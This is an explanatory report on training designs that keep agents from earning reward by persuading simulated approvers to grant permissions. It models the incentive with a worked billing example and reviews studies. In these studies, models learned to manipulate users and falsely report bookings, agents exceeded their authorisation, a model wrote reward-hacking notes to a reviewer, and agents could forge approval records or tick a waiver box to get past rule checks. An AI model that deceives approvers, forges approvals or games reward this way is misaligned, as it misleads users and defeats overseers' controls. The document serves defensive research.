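# Training designs that keep persuading a simulated approver from earning reward

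## How persuading an approver comes to earn reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour from high-scoring attempts becomes more frequent. AI companies use this training method to turn language models into agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a database, a browser or a code editor. Many of these tasks involve other people, and a second language model often plays these people during training.

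Some of the people the simulator plays have power over the agent. A simulated manager may give the agent access to a database, and a simulated customer may let it spend more than they first agreed. If the extra permission makes the task easier, and well-argued requests win it more often than plain ones, then well-argued requests will lead to high scores more often. The training algorithm will then make such requests more frequent, whether or not the agent should have had the permission. Developers have several ways to prevent this, which either keep the argument from affecting the permission or keep the permission from affecting the score.

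### Learning from how an episode ends

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. At each step of an episode, the agent is in some state (the conversation so far, plus the condition of the files or records it works on) and takes an action, either sending a message or calling a tool. The agent's policy gives the probability of every possible action in every state. In a language model, the weights determine these probabilities, and training changes the weights. Papers on agents also use "policy" for a company's regulations about refunds or access, which are better called rules.

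A reward is a number that the environment assigns to a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In the eight simulated-user environments of *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the agent earns reward gradually as it makes progress. Many other set-ups use outcome reward, which comes only at the end of the episode and depends only on the final result.

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this design in its simplest form. Agents handled 165 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, looking up and changing records in a working database, while OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer. Conversations could run to 30 turns. The agent earned 1 if it completed the task as instructed and 0 if it did not. The original tasks had also required the agent to mention certain facts to the customer, but the researchers dropped that requirement because it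 interfered with learning to use the tools. After that, what the agent said to the customer could affect its score only through what the customer did next.

The adjustment itself is usually some form of policy-gradient update:

change in weights ∝ sum over steps t of A × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in state sₜ, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the episode went than expected. The update makes the episode's actions more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Zhao and colleagues computed A with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempted the same task eight times, and the advantage of each attempt was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

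GRPO in its ordinary form gives every step of an episode the same advantage. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a useful question to the customer and a pointless repeat of a failed search therefore get the same credit. So a success in the twentieth turn makes a sentence from the third turn more probable. This is fine in principle, since an agent could hardly learn to ask early questions otherwise. The paper proposes a finer method, which compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation and credits each turn with how much better than average things went from there. Finer credit doesn't protect against persuasion, though, because if a persuasive request really does raise the chance of success, a more exact method will pick it out sooner.

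### Why the environment contains someone who can say yes

Developers want agents to ask before they overstep, but current agents often do not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested four models on 286 tasks in a range of configurations. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. In one case, the user asked for a diagnosis of a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent posted the user's sensitive code there under the user's account, then reported the correct fix, so a check of the result alone would have missed the violation. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the rest. Agents may ask more on tasks where they would have stayed within their authorisation anyway, but the correlation gives developers a reason to want more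 asking.

Teaching a model when to ask may not be enough. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had ten models choose whether to go ahead with a proposed action or check with the user, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model checked less often when carrying out the tasks, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Pochampally also notes that an agent that asks about everything is useless. Models therefore need to practice on requests that succeed, requests that fail, and tasks that need no request, in an environment where someone answers them.

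In a deployed system, users may approve actions one at a time, a model may review them, or users may set rules in advance, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Even a modest training run involves too many conversations for real people to be the approvers, though they would be the natural choice. Zhao and colleagues' run had 33,000 conversations, from 25 passes through 165 tasks with eight attempts at each. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for simulating users: human conversations are expensive to collect, difficult to reproduce and hard to scale. Privacy is another obstacle, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated environments, adds that real users are too unpredictable or too scarce for reinforcement learning.

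The approver is the simulated party that decides during an episode whether the agent gets an extra permission. It may be a user, a manager or a plain program. An escalation request is a message or call in which the agent asks for a permission it does not have. A grant is the approver's decision to give it. In a small test-environment example from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), the agent works out overnight how to rebook a flight, proposes the option to a simulated user in the morning, and books it once the user approves.

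Unlike the approver, the overseer scores the agent's steps for training. It may be a person, a model or a program, and one model can fill both roles. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants rewarded directly by the simulated user they were talking to did better on a standard test than assistants rewarded by a separate judge. With this arrangement, an agent can earn reward more directly by pleasing its conversation partner, which also scores it. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents judged by a model may learn to produce convincing conversations without bringing about the right result. They recommend comparing the final database with a target instead. The agent then can't earn reward by persuading the overseer, but it can still earn reward by persuading the approver, because a database that matches its target may look the same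 however the agent got access.

A request is entitled if the approver should grant it under the environment's rules, given the true facts, and unentitled if the approver should refuse it. A good training set needs plenty of both. Zeng and colleagues complain that earlier training data contain mostly smooth successes and too few cases where a user's wishes conflict with a limit or an approval requirement, and they start their tasks close to such limits. An agent learns most about boundaries in these cases, but it also has the most to gain in them from persuading the approver to grant an unentitled request.

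### Two factors

Consider an agent just before it writes an escalation request. Let V1 be the outcome reward it can expect from that point with the permission, and V0 the reward it can expect without it. If the request has probability p of success, the expected reward after making it is

p × V1 + (1 − p) × V0 = V0 + p × (V1 − V0).

Now let p0 be the chance of a grant after a plain request and p1 the chance after a persuasive one, in the same state. Subtracting one expected reward from the other gives the reward gain from persuasion:

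**reward gain from persuasion = (p1 − p0) × (V1 − V0)**

The reward from persuasion is the product of how far argument moves the approver and how much the permission is worth in the task. If the permission is useless, or if the approver's decision never depends on how the agent puts its case, persuasion earns nothing and does no harm to training. Whether the agent is entitled to the permission does not affect this reward.

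The derivation makes three assumptions. First, the wording of the request must affect the rest of the episode only through the grant. If a long plea uses up turns in an episode with a turn limit, it slightly reduces the expected reward, which the formula omits. Second, the outcome check must not depend on how the agent got permission. A check that failed every episode with an improper grant would lower V1, perhaps below V0, in which case persuasion would reduce reward. Third, the approver must not also be the overseer, because persuasion could then raise the score directly.

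### An example with numbers

An agent in a simulated company has to correct wrong charges in the billing records. It can file corrections through a slow form, or it can ask the simulated manager for direct write access to the billing database. The reward is 1 if the charges are right at the end and 0 otherwise. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

In the unentitled episodes, the agent works for another department, and the company's rules reserve write access for the billing team. The agent succeeds 50% of the time with the form and 90% of the time with write access. The manager grants 10% of plain requests and 60% of persuasive ones. In the entitled episodes, the agent works for the billing team on a repair that the form can rarely handle, so it succeeds 10% of the time without write access and 90% of the time with it. Here the manager grants 80% of plain requests and 95% of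 persuasive ones.

| | Unentitled episodes | Entitled episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the permission (V0) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Success with the permission (V1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a grant, plain request (p0) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a grant, persuasive request (p1) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Expected reward, no request | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward, plain request | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Expected reward, persuasive request | 0.74 | 0.86 |
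| Reward gain from persuasion | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The entitled column shows why developers want the approver in the environment. A plain request there raises expected reward from 0.10 to 0.74, so training strongly rewards asking when the rules allow it. Persuasion adds another 0.12, which is (0.95 − 0.80) × (0.90 − 0.10).

The problem is in the unentitled column. A plain request earns only 0.04 more than staying silent, because the manager nearly always refuses. A persuasive request earns 0.24 more than silence, which is (0.60 − 0.10) × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.20 more than a plain request. Over 100 unentitled episodes, switching from plain to persuasive requests produces 50 more grants that the rules forbid and 20 more successes, but only the successes affect the reward.

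The agent also does not need to distinguish between the two kinds of episode. Persuasion earns more reward than plain asking in both, so arguing hard for every permission is the better habit whatever the mix. With equal numbers of each kind, the average gain is 0.16.

### No intent is needed

The update favors persuasive requests whether or not the agent has worked out the manager's weaknesses and set out to use them. Suppose that in unentitled episodes the agent always makes a request, and that the request is persuasive with probability q. Its expected reward is then 0.54 + 0.20q, which is highest when every request is persuasive. In a large group of attempts, half of them plain and half persuasive, the average reward is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.48. GRPO would give the persuasive attempts an advantage of about +0.21 on average and the plain ones about −0.21. A group of eight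 is far too small to show this difference reliably, but over the thousands of groups in a training run the noise averages out and the difference remains.

This requires only some initial variation in the requests. Language models vary in this way because they learned from human writing full of pleas and sales talk, and because developers sample their outputs with some randomness during training. If q starts very low, it rises slowly at first because persuasive requests rarely turn up for the update to strengthen, and if q starts at 0, it would never rise.

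The simulated approver does not learn from being persuaded. Phan and colleagues write the usual objective as the expected task reward over conversations between the agent and a frozen simulator, so training changes only the agent's weights. Wording that persuades the simulator early in training will still persuade it at the end. The simulator may also be more lenient than a person. When Phan and colleagues ran one fixed agent on a customer-service test, it succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. These figures measure task success and don't count permissions separately, so they do not establish that simulated managers grant too much, but they make it unwise to assume that p0 and p1 in training match those of real people.

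Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related habit that developed during a real training run. In February 2026, the company noticed that its model Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from training environments that did mention one. Anthropic treated it as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, and went back to a version from three days earlier. The company didn't report how much the notes had raised any score, so this case doesn't measure whether persuasion earned reward. But because the model wrote notes even when there was no reviewer, they look more like a habit carried over from training than a plan.

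### Persuading and informing

An approver that ignored everything the agent said would often be a bad one. Requests contain facts, such as that the repair is part of an assigned job, that a backup exists, or that the form rejects this type of error. If those facts are true and the rules make them relevant, a manager who learns of them should be more willing to grant the request. So if a fuller message makes a grant more likely, that doesn't prove there is a fault.

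The running example separates the two by stipulation. The plain request already states every true fact that bears on the rules, and the persuasive one states the same facts but adds pressure, such as false urgency, flattery or a confident assurance that other managers always agree. The difference between p1 and p0 therefore comes only from the pressure. The line is harder to draw outside a constructed example, and a message can mislead without saying anything false if it leaves out a fact that counts against the request. For example, an agent can mislead the manager by truthfully describing the damage from the wrong charges at length but never mentioning which department it works for.

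The effect on unentitled requests separates persuasion from information fairly well. True and complete information should make the approver more likely to grant entitled requests and less likely to grant unentitled ones, while persuasion makes both more likely to be granted. In the example, the manager's chance of granting an entitled request rises from 80% to 95%, which better information alone could explain. But the chance of granting an unentitled request also rises, from 10% to 60%, which better information can't explain.

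Developers sometimes train persuasion on purpose. In PersuadeGym, one of the environments of Qian and colleagues, the agent argues against a simulated user's opinion and succeeds if the user's attitude changes, so the reward matches what the designers want to teach. In the billing manager example, the designers want to teach accurate billing and proper requests, but the agent also learns to persuade the manager because doing so raises the same score.

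### Where a design can break the chain

A designer can shrink the first factor, p1 − p0, by making the approver's decision depend less on the agent's rhetoric. Another option is to accept that argument may still win permissions but stop crediting the second factor, V1 − V0, to the request, so that the success a grant makes possible no longer reinforces the words that obtained it. A designer can also leave both factors alone and add a penalty, so that a request the rules forbid is no longer worth making. Each of these designs can go wrong in the entitled column, where a plain request earns 0.64 more than silence. If a design removes that difference without adding another incentive, the agent has no reason to learn to ask.

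## What happens when agents are trained on simulated users they can influence

The billing example uses invented numbers. No published training run appears to have measured the same thing in an agent that wins permissions by argument and earns reward only for the task it then completes. The nearest experiments use simulated users who rate the agent, change their opinions or hand over money. Training in these experiments usually made models more persuasive and often less honest.

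### Learning from a simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that started this line of research, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Chatbot companies have commercial reasons to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because they are free and reflect what customers like. The researchers wanted to know what else a model would learn from such training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and in most settings they used the same model to play the user.

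Their algorithm was an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only replies individually labeled good or bad, which suits user feedback because users rarely compare two answers to the same question. In each iteration, the latest model held a new batch of conversations, and the simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings over each conversation, marked the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. KTO then made the replies in the top group more likely and those in the bottom group less likely.

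The experiments used four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in total. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking and clearly wanted to carry on. They rated encouragement highly, and the model learned to give it. It praised one pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the user's question implied, however extreme.

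In the booking setting, the user wanted a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. Every booking attempt failed with an error the user could not see, and users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to report a successful booking, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to raise doubts about whether the user should book.

The action-advice setting most resembles the problem of permissions. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as gambling or skipping medication. After the model's first reply, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the environment sampled the user's decision with that probability. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.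 The reward gain from persuasion has the same two factors, the reply's effect on the chance of a decision and the decision's effect on later reward. KTO treated every reply in a top-rated conversation as a good example, so the later ratings also reinforced the earlier advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some cases of action-advice. Under KTO, new behaviour arises only through random variation in the model's replies, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. It also appeared when the researchers trained three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. These are small models by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about current ones from the exact rates.

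### Finding the users who give way

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, which is implausible. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning they could give harmful replies good ratings. The model could read background notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

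The model could learn to target gameable users without reading that they were gullible. In one variant, gameable users liked red things and the others liked blue things, and the model learned to target the red group even faster. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

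If some simulated managers give way to pressure and others don't, training could therefore produce an agent that puts its case plainly to the strict ones and pleads with the lenient ones. An average over all managers would then understate the problem. General tests may miss it too. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When they prompted a trained model to write out its motives before replying, it almost always presented the harmful encouragement as good for the user.

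### Safety data and a veto

Williams and colleagues tried two repairs. The first mixed standard safety examples into every iteration. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The model scored better on the general tests, though, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the repair had worked.

The second repair was a veto, in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before KTO training. The veto was tested with a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. Another version used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The veto often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

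In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Honest replies that mentioned the error usually got low ratings, and the veto removed false confirmations, which got high ones. The remaining replies avoided the error and still pleased the user, for example by asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather. The veto model often let these through, although it could see the failed booking and had been explicitly instructed that hiding an error was deception, so KTO reinforced them. The error messages may also have contributed, because they ended with an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which could have made discouragement easier for the model to discover.

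In the therapy and political settings, the veto failed differently. It removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In all four settings, the users' ratings still rewarded influence, and the veto only limited which forms of influence the model could learn from.

Researchers still train assistants on simulated users' ratings, as in the experiments of *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, published in October 2026.

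### When persuasion is the goal

For Williams and colleagues, manipulation was an unwanted by-product. Other researchers reward persuasion directly, and their results give a better idea of how much persuasive skill a model can learn this way.

In PersuadeGym, the environment built by Qian and colleagues, the simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a statement. The agent earns a sixth of a point for each of the six steps the user can move toward strong disagreement. An untrained Qwen3-4B model scored 0.405, or about two and a half steps. Versions trained under four reward schemes scored between 0.452 and 0.579. The gain is modest. An untrained model of the same family with 14 billion parameters scored 0.532, and the test had only 42 statements. The trained versions also started by imitating conversations from GPT-4o, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole improvement.

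Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They trained Qwen3-4B to persuade a larger model, which played people with hidden reasons for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. The persuader earned 3 points for full acceptance and 1 for conditional acceptance, and lost 1 if the person stayed undecided and 3 if they refused. Its reward also included a judge's score for strategy.

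Their method, PROBE-RPO, also rewards progress during the conversation. After each turn, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener model three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. It subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" and averages the results to get a belief score B between −1 and 1. The reward for turn t is

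(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2,

so the persuader earns reward for changing the listener's attitude, and gets no credit for openness that was there from the start.

On 120 new scenarios, the PROBE-RPO model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without special training. The extra reward made a large difference, since a version trained only on the listener's final decision reached 24.2%, and adding the judge's score raised this to 35.8%. When rewards came only at the end, all four attempts at a scenario often got the same result, so the algorithm had no differences to learn from.

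The skill also carried over to listeners the model had not trained with. On half of the scenarios, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time. So it had learned more than tricks that work on a single simulator, a problem Zeng and colleagues saw in LOGIGEN when the simulated user's replies varied too little. Much of what it learned looks like ordinary salesmanship. It opened by asking about the listener's concerns roughly 80% of the time, then moved to concrete plans and requests for commitment.

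Some of this skill also works on people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Simulated customers and real people both preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's about 56% of the time (520 of 925 comparisons for real people). Only 2.6% of that model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3% before training, so false claims can explain little of the preference. Dishonesty grew more in the other model's social media posts, where the rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, although the first model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

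### Winning concessions

A simulated user who gives money is a little closer to a manager who grants access. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a fundraising agent trained to choose among 27 persuasive strategies. The agent earned reward when a simulated donor agreed to give, earned more for larger donations, and lost some if the donor later had second thoughts. The simulated donors could be very easy to persuade. In the sample conversation, the donor offers to contribute as soon as the agent says it is a relief to meet people who still care.

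Agents trained to bargain learn more aggressive tactics. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained against a simulated seller and learned to open with aggressive offers, then adjust its language to keep the negotiation from breaking down. In *EvoEmo* (2025), an evolutionary search selected sellers for the price they obtained, and the sellers moved towards psychological pressure and mild deception. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where one side knew more than the other, reinforcement learning for better deals increased deception, although the reward did not explicitly favour it and the training method kept the agents close to their original behaviour. The better-informed side's lies were not credible enough to move the price much, so deception can increase in training even when it brings little benefit.

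System cards, the reports AI companies publish about new models, are less useful here because they cover tests of persuasion but not how it grows during training. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that a "helpful-only" version of the model scored in the range for its second tier of harmful manipulation on a simulated influence campaign. It adds that the test appears saturated and that the test's targets were simulated.

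### From ratings to permissions

In nearly all these experiments, the agent earns reward directly for the simulated person's reaction, whether that is a rating, a purchase, a donation or a lower price. A grant of permission, by contrast, leads to reward only by making a task easier to complete. The experiments also have no rules about who may have access to what, so they can't show whether an agent would learn to press for permissions it isn't entitled to.

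In the billing example, the indirect route weakens the incentive by more than half. If the agent earned 1 for every grant, regardless of what happened to the billing records, a persuasive request would earn 0.50 more than a plain one in unentitled episodes. With outcome reward it earns only 0.20 more, because the agent often succeeds without access and sometimes fails with it. Rewards vary randomly between attempts by about the same amount in both cases, so the algorithm would need roughly six times as many attempts to detect the smaller difference equally reliably.

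That would slow learning, but probably not prevent it. The model still learned manipulation when only 2% of users were gameable, and so only 2% of conversations rewarded it. The action-advice setting also shows that training can reinforce a message for a decision it brings about, at least when the reward follows one turn later. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, an essay by researchers who build such simulators, argues that reinforcement learning at sufficient scale will find any message that coerces a simulated user into cooperating, even if a person would have refused.

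Long episodes are the main reason for doubt. An agent may ask for access early and finish the task twenty turns later, after many other actions that also affect the result. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and they saw no significantly more harmful behaviour than in conversations of one or two turns. They blamed their algorithm and expected better ones to make manipulation more effective. If they are right, the methods that teach agents to complete longer tasks will also make it easier for agents to learn that a persuasive request early in an episode increases the reward at the end.

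## Approvers that decide by fixed rules

The most direct way to stop an agent from arguing its way to a permission is to let a program make the decision. A rule-based approver is a function of two inputs:

f(verified state, structured request) → grant or refuse

The verified state is the set of records that the agent cannot alter, such as the list of who works in each department. The structured request is a form with fixed fields, such as the database, the kind of access and the job that requires it. The agent can attach a message to the form, but the program does not read it, so a persuasive request gets the same decision as a plain one. This means p1 equals p0 and the reward gain from persuasion is zero, however much the permission is worth.

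This follows from how the approver works and needs no experiment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states a similar result as a theorem. If an authorization function is deterministic, runs outside the language model and checks every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that the function denies. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, an agent that finds a database password in a shared folder could access the database without going through the approver.

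The theorem limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't rule out attempts to do more. When the gain from persuasive requests is zero, training neither encourages nor discourages them, so an agent that pleaded with managers before training may still do so afterwards.

### One request, step by step

In the billing example, the agent calls a request tool and enters the billing database, write access and a job number. The program looks up the job and checks that it is open and belongs to this agent. It then checks that the agent is in the billing department. If every check passes, the program grants write access until the job closes. Otherwise it refuses and returns the condition that failed. A language model playing the manager can report the decision in its own words and answer questions about it, but cannot change it.

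In the unentitled episodes, the department check fails whatever the message contains, so the expected reward is 0.50 whether the agent makes a persuasive request, a plain one or none. In the entitled episodes, rules without errors grant every request, so the expected reward for asking is 0.90, compared with 0.86 for a persuasive request to the simulated manager. A plain request now earns 0.80 more than no request, up from 0.64, so the agent has a stronger reason to learn to ask. But it has no reason to avoid pointless requests in the unentitled episodes, because asking doesn't lower its reward.

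The rules also need a default for missing information. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into rules for an agent's tool calls. It distinguishes preconditions, which block an action until some fact holds, from prohibitions, which block an action while some fact holds. When the fact is missing, a precondition blocks the action and a prohibition allows it.

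The program can also fail. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires a refusal whenever the rules are unavailable. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, instead let an action through if the check crashed, so that faulty code would not block legitimate work. This is reasonable when testing a finished agent but risky in training, because an agent that stumbled on an input that crashes the check could earn reward by sending it again.

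Experiments with already-trained agents suggest that such rules withstand false stories. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer lies about a booking to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agents handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with a check that read the booking record, and in at most 1 of 16 without it. Yu and colleagues planted instructions in a simulated bank customer's documents, including false claims that the customer had already approved a transfer. Without the rules, 50 of 144 such attacks succeeded, but with them none did, although the agent tried to carry out the attacker's order in 61 cases. In seven cases, the agent instead sent money to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed. None of these agents had trained against the rules, so they had no chance to learn what would get past them.

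### Policies compiled into a database

LOGIGEN, the system that Zeng and colleagues built to generate training tasks, puts the rules inside the database as triggers, which are pieces of code that run automatically whenever someone adds or changes a record. An AI agent called the Architect expands a few business rules into a full written policy, designs the database tables and then translates the policy into triggers. Some triggers run before a change and reject it with a POLICY_VIOLATION error if the policy forbids it. Others run afterwards and make follow-up changes, such as opening an approval record for an expensive flight. Another agent compares each stage with the one before and runs the code. The Architect succeeded in 68.5% of attempts, and the project produced over 2,000 environments with about ten tasks each.

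The agent in training reads the written policy and talks to a simulated user. Its tool descriptions include warnings about the triggers, and each error message includes the broken rule and a hint. The agent cannot argue a forbidden change past a trigger, because a trigger checks only the proposed record and the rest of the database.

The reward ignores the conversation too. When LOGIGEN creates a task, it has an agent carry it out and saves the resulting database as the target. At the end of a training episode, a program counts the rows that appear in only one of the two databases, leaving out technical details such as automatic ID numbers and timestamps. The agent succeeds if the count is zero. The same count also measures progress at each turn:

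progress = 1 − (current difference from the target ÷ initial difference from the target)

If the database starts out differing from the target by four rows and the agent removes two of those differences, progress rises from 0 to 0.5. Zeng and colleagues used the turn-by-turn changes only to penalize steps that reduced progress, and they added a penalty for forbidden writes.

When the right response is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing can pass a database comparison. *τ*-bench, an older test, also compares databases. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of *τ*-bench's airline tasks, because refusing a customer leaves the records unchanged. Doing nothing would fail in the billing example, because the agent has to correct the charges whether or not it gets access.

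Environments of this kind can train capable agents. On *τ*²-Bench, which tests customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, LOGIGEN training raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model from 40.7% to 79.5%, close to GPT-5's 80.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 30.8% to 71.8%. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gains. Imitating about 3,000 successful conversations had already brought the larger model to 62.7%, and imitating 20,000 brought it to 77.5% without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and these tests, which may have inflated the scores. The scores measure only task completion, so they don't show whether the agents became more or less inclined to argue for permissions.

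### Fields the agent fills in itself

The formula guarantees only that the agent's wording doesn't affect the decision. If the agent supplies some of the facts that the rules check, it can still lie about them.

Zeng and colleagues' appendix contains a complete example, a travel desk for company employees. One of the original business rules requires a manager's approval for flights over $1,000. In the expanded policy, the limit depends on the company and the employee's rank. The policy also waives approval for directors and vice presidents on flights under $500, and for everyone on emergency bookings, meaning those made less than three time steps before departure. The Architect thus exempted late bookings that the original rules had recorded as violations.

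For other flights over the limit, a trigger opens a record marked "pending" in a table of approvals. A manager is then supposed to decide, but the agent can add and change records in that table. When the agent changes "pending" to "approved", a trigger checks that the named approver is active, ranks as manager or above and is not the traveler, but it does not check that this person made the decision. If the agent leaves the name blank, the trigger skips these checks. Once the record is approved, another trigger issues the ticket. The agent can also mark the pending flight as ticketed directly, since no trigger prevents it.

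| What the approval rule depends on | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Employee's rank | Company records, which the agent can only read |
| Price limit for that rank | Company records, which the agent can only read |
| Price of the flight | The agent |
| Booking and departure times | The agent |
| Name of the approver | The agent, who may leave it blank |
| Approved or denied | The agent |

Comparing the final database with the target would catch some forgeries. If the approval is still pending in the target, a forged one makes the two databases differ and the episode fails. But if the target contains an approval, a forged record may match it exactly, and the agent earns the full reward without asking anyone. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines the database comparison with a score for how closely the agent's tool calls follow a reference solution, which might expose a forged approval that the database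 check misses. It would be safer to remove the agent's write access to the approvals table, take prices from a fare list and read the time from the system.

Similar gaps in the billing example would earn the agent more reward than persuasion did. Suppose the request form has a box marked "urgent" that waives the department check, and the program accepts whatever the agent enters. In unentitled episodes, ticking the box raises the chance of a grant from 0 to 1 and the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.90. This gain of 0.40 is twice what a persuasive paragraph earned from the simulated manager. Ticking the box would also be easier to learn, because it works every time.

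Language models may need little practice to discover that they can satisfy a rule-based approver by making up details. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, found that agents made up details such as error codes when no honest answer could satisfy all their rules, and kept doing so once they had started. An agent that has to finish a repair but lacks permission to make it faces a similar conflict.

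Yu and colleagues guard against false claims by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages. Their attacks put false claims in prose but did not try to alter the fields that the rules check. The user's messages are another weak point. In the airline tests, 61% of refusals came from a rule requiring the user to confirm a change first. If a language model plays the user, an agent in training can learn to persuade it to confirm, and the program will treat that confirmation as a fact. This may be acceptable when the decision belongs to the user, such as changing their own flight, but not when a simulated colleague vouches for the agent's right to use someone else's database.

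Persuasion can also earn reward again if a language model fills in the form from the conversation. Yu and colleagues describe a related system, VeriGuard, in which a model matches the agent's data to the inputs of fixed rules each time the agent acts. Arguments might sway that model even though they cannot affect the rules themselves.

### Mistakes in the rules

Writing correct rules is hard. Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract rules from written policies. Of the candidate rules, 37% of those for an airline and 13% of those for a shop had structural defects. One rule required customers to log in before the agent used any tool, including the tools for logging in. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected these rules. In a separate trial without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

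Those checks can't detect a rule that works but misstates the policy. A phone company's policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, and the model turned this into a ban on payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. In conversations that had ended well, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A developer could run the same test on a training environment before training starts.

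People make similar mistakes when they write rules. Reddy and colleagues wrote their rules by hand and checked each refusal against a correct solution of the task. Their cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked something, but their baggage rule was right only 2 times out of 42. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, a rule against changing basic-economy flights also blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. The hand-written rules they used for comparison had the same error, so the comparison did not reveal it.

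A rule that wrongly refuses a request during training may teach the agent to stop asking in every similar case, whereas the same error after training affects only one task. LOGIGEN could hide this problem because its targets come from actions that the triggers allowed. If a trigger wrongly forbids an action, no task will require it, so the agent can score perfectly while learning a policy that differs from the written one.

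### Cases the rules do not cover

Even accurate rules don't cover every situation. Suppose an agent from another department is on loan to the billing team for a week, and the only record of this is a note from the head of finance. The agent is entitled to write access, but the program denies it because the agent's department is not billing.

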